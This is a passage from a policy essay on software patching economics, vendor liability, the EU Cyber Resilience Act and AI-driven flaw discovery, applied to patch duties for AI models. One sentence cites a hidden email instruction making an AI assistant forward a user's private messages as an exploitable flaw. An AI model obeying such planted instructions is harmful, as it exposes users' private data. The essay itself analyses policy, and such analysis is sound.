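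Compensating users for damage gives them less reason to install patches. Suppose installing a patch costs a firm $1,000, and leaving the flaw open costs it $2,000 on average. A firm that bears its own losses will patch, but one that expects full compensation won't, which doubles the total cost from $1,000 to an average of $2,000.

August and Tunca find that holding vendors liable for damage does not help in the short run, while the quality of the software is fixed. In the long run, when vendors can invest in safer code, it raises that investment and benefits society if attackers rarely strike before a patch exists, although a government standard can be better still. If attackers often strike first, liability for damage does not help, and the best policy is to make vendors pay part of users' patching costs, provided those costs are not too high.

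This argument against liability is much weaker for a hosted model, because its users have no patch to install and so compensating them cannot make them neglect one. Deployers who have to recheck their services after each patch are more like the firm with the $1,000 cost, and the idea of sharing the cost does apply to them.

Liability also matters more when customers' losses differ, as they do between light and heavy users of a chatbot. If a flaw costs one hospital $1 million and most customers nothing, the product's price barely changes, and the vendor has little reason to act unless it is liable to the hospital. A patch can help whether or not losses differ, as long as it is cheap enough to write or install.

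### Patches protect only those who install them

Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 unpatched computers in over 150 countries (August, Dao and Kim, *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, 2018). A month after that, despite worldwide news coverage of WannaCry, another attack, NotPetya, spread through the same flaw. It cost the shipping company Maersk alone between $200 million and $300 million.

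Many users don't install patches because doing so is expensive. A careful company tests each patch on spare machines before installing it on the ones it relies on, and studies put the cost at around $1,000 per server. Patches can also cause failures, as in 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers.

In August and colleagues' model, an unpatched user has a π<sub>s</sub>u chance of suffering a spreading attack, where π<sub>s</sub> is the chance that an attack appears and u is the share of users who are unpatched. The user's loss from an attack is α<sub>s</sub>v, which grows with v, the value of the software to that user. If this is the only risk, a user gains by patching when the expected loss, π<sub>s</sub>u × α<sub>s</sub>v, is more than the cost of patching.

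Suppose patching costs $1,000, an attack has a 50% chance of appearing, and a successful attack destroys the whole value of the software. Suppose also that 40% of users are unpatched, and that an attack's chance of reaching any one of them equals the unpatched share. A company that values the software at $10,000 expects to lose $2,000 if it doesn't patch, so it patches. A company that values it at $3,000 expects to lose $600, so it doesn't. If the unpatched share fell to 10%, the first company would expect to lose only $500 and would stop patching too. Each user who patches makes patching less worthwhile for the others, so some machines always stay unpatched, and they endanger every other unpatched machine.

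August and colleagues propose charging users for the right to refuse updates and giving a discount to those who accept automatic ones. In their model this raises security and the vendor's profit, although it can leave society slightly worse off when automatic updates are little burden to users, because the vendor also uses its prices to restrict sales. AI developers could similarly charge deployers more to stay on an old version of a hosted model. A bank, for example, would then have a reason to weigh the risk of keeping the old version against the work of checking the new one.

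Patches still lagged well behind attacks in 2026. Known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to be patched, according to the rating agency Moody's (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). But 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to figures from the security firm Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed about a quarter of the flaws they detected from the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

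A developer that has a patch can apply it to a hosted model for all users at once. Private copies of open-weight models will stay vulnerable until their holders update them, just as many Windows machines were still open to the WannaCry attack in 2017 after Microsoft had released a fix.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has since adopted the first broad legal duty to maintain software. The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and covers almost every product with digital elements sold in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

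From that date a manufacturer must set a support period of at least five years for each product, or less if people can be expected to use the product for less time, and tell buyers when it ends. During that period the manufacturer must deal with flaws without delay, in proportion to the risk, and provide free security updates. It must also keep a list of the software components in the product, test the product regularly, give outsiders a contact address for reporting flaws, and publish information about flaws it has fixed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

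The support period answers manufacturers' complaint that post-sale duties never end. The duty to patch during that period also gives them some reason to take care before release. Suppose a company expects to ship a program with 40 serious flaws, each of which will cost $50,000 to patch over five years. Better testing that halved the number of flaws would save it $1 million. Without the duty, the company could abandon the program after a year and avoid most of the patching costs without improving its testing. But the saving from better testing includes only the cost of patches, not the harm the flaws do.

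Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" flaws. According to *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a flaw counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused it in somebody's system without permission. A problem that stays inside the company's own development systems counts only if it could compromise products in use.

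The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency:

- Within 24 hours the manufacturer sends an early warning.
- Within 72 hours it sends general information and a first assessment.
- For a flaw, a final report follows no later than 14 days after a patch or other correction is available.
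- For a severe incident, the final report follows within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The manufacturer files each report once, through a platform that went live in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The platform passes the report to the national response teams in the countries where the product is on sale. The authorities can delay this in exceptional circumstances, since attackers could use a report about an unpatched flaw.

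The Act covers only some AI systems. ChatGPT's phone app is a product under the Act, and the remote computing it needs probably counts as part of the product. A model that people reach only through a website is generally a service, which the Act does not cover. The Act's duties also concern only flaws that an attacker can exploit. If a hidden instruction in an email could make an AI assistant forward a user's private messages, the developer would have to fix the flaw. The dosage flaw involves no attacker, so the Act would not require a report or a patch.

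### More flaws than people can fix

The main duties will take effect at an awkward time, because AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them. The public catalogue of software flaws gained 93,450 entries between January and 9 November 2026, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is nearly twice the total for all of 2025.

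Anthropic runs one of the largest searches for software flaws, Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and uses the company's strongest models to examine widely used software. The company keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. Many of the maintainers, the people who look after these projects, are volunteers. The table compares the totals for May, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

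| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100 flaws a month. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

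VulnCheck gives a harsher account, counting only 217 fixes, with 15 added between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of candidate flaws rose by almost 12,000. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 covers entries the ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

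The backlog looks worse than it is for other reasons too. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, and some are false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, had examined 34 reports by early November and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

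False alarms take up maintainers' scarce time just as real flaws do. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on 8 October the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000. Its new scanning service lets maintainers receive findings directly, which moves much of the checking to them. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that confirms each flaw before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are Cornelißen's own, but they suggest that maintainers fix more flaws when the sender does the checking.

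Anthropic is nonetheless giving maintainers less time. Under *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days, starting with reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw won't stay secret for three months. The company will include a suggested patch where possible and agree to longer timelines for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

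Arora's 2010 study suggests that vendors patch faster when flaws are published earlier. A company can do this by moving engineers onto the problem, but a volunteer with a day job may have no one else to assign. If the publication deadline arrives before a patch is ready, attackers learn about the flaw while users cannot yet fix it.

The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this by putting the duty on companies that sell products. If a router contains curl, the router's manufacturer has to deal with any flaw in curl, report the flaw to curl's maintainers and share any fix it writes. The organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and cannot be fined. The law should therefore get paid engineers working on some of the backlog, though only from December 2027.

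### Applying the software record to AI models

Publicity has pushed software vendors to patch because outsiders can find a flaw, prove that it exists and set a date for publishing it. Researchers could do the same for hosted models. A short deadline would suit these better than it would suit most software, because a patch replaces the old version for every user. Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model is riskier because old copies stay vulnerable permanently.

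Outside pressure will probably be weaker for flaws like the dosage error, though. Security researchers can earn money and a reputation by finding ways to break into Windows, but few people make a living checking a chatbot's drug doses in very long conversations. Publicity would have little effect on these flaws unless developers published the reports of harm they receive.

Software patches are also easier to check than model patches. If a program crashes when it opens a certain file, the maintainer can change the code and open the file again. A patch to a model usually makes a wrong answer rarer without ruling it out, so a ledger that listed model errors as "fixed" would mislead people unless it also gave the error rates before and after the patch.

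AI developers are likely to face a similar backlog. They already use AI to search for failures in their own models, and an automated search can find thousands of bad answers overnight. A leading developer has far more staff than curl does, but it still could not retrain a model for each bad answer. If the law gave developers 30 days to fix every failure they found, they would have a reason to search less, or to block whole subjects with crude filters.

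A workable duty would give developers less time to fix flaws that can do more harm. In the dosage case, the developer might have one day to restrict the chatbot's answers and a month to correct the model, while a misquoted poem could be corrected in the next version.
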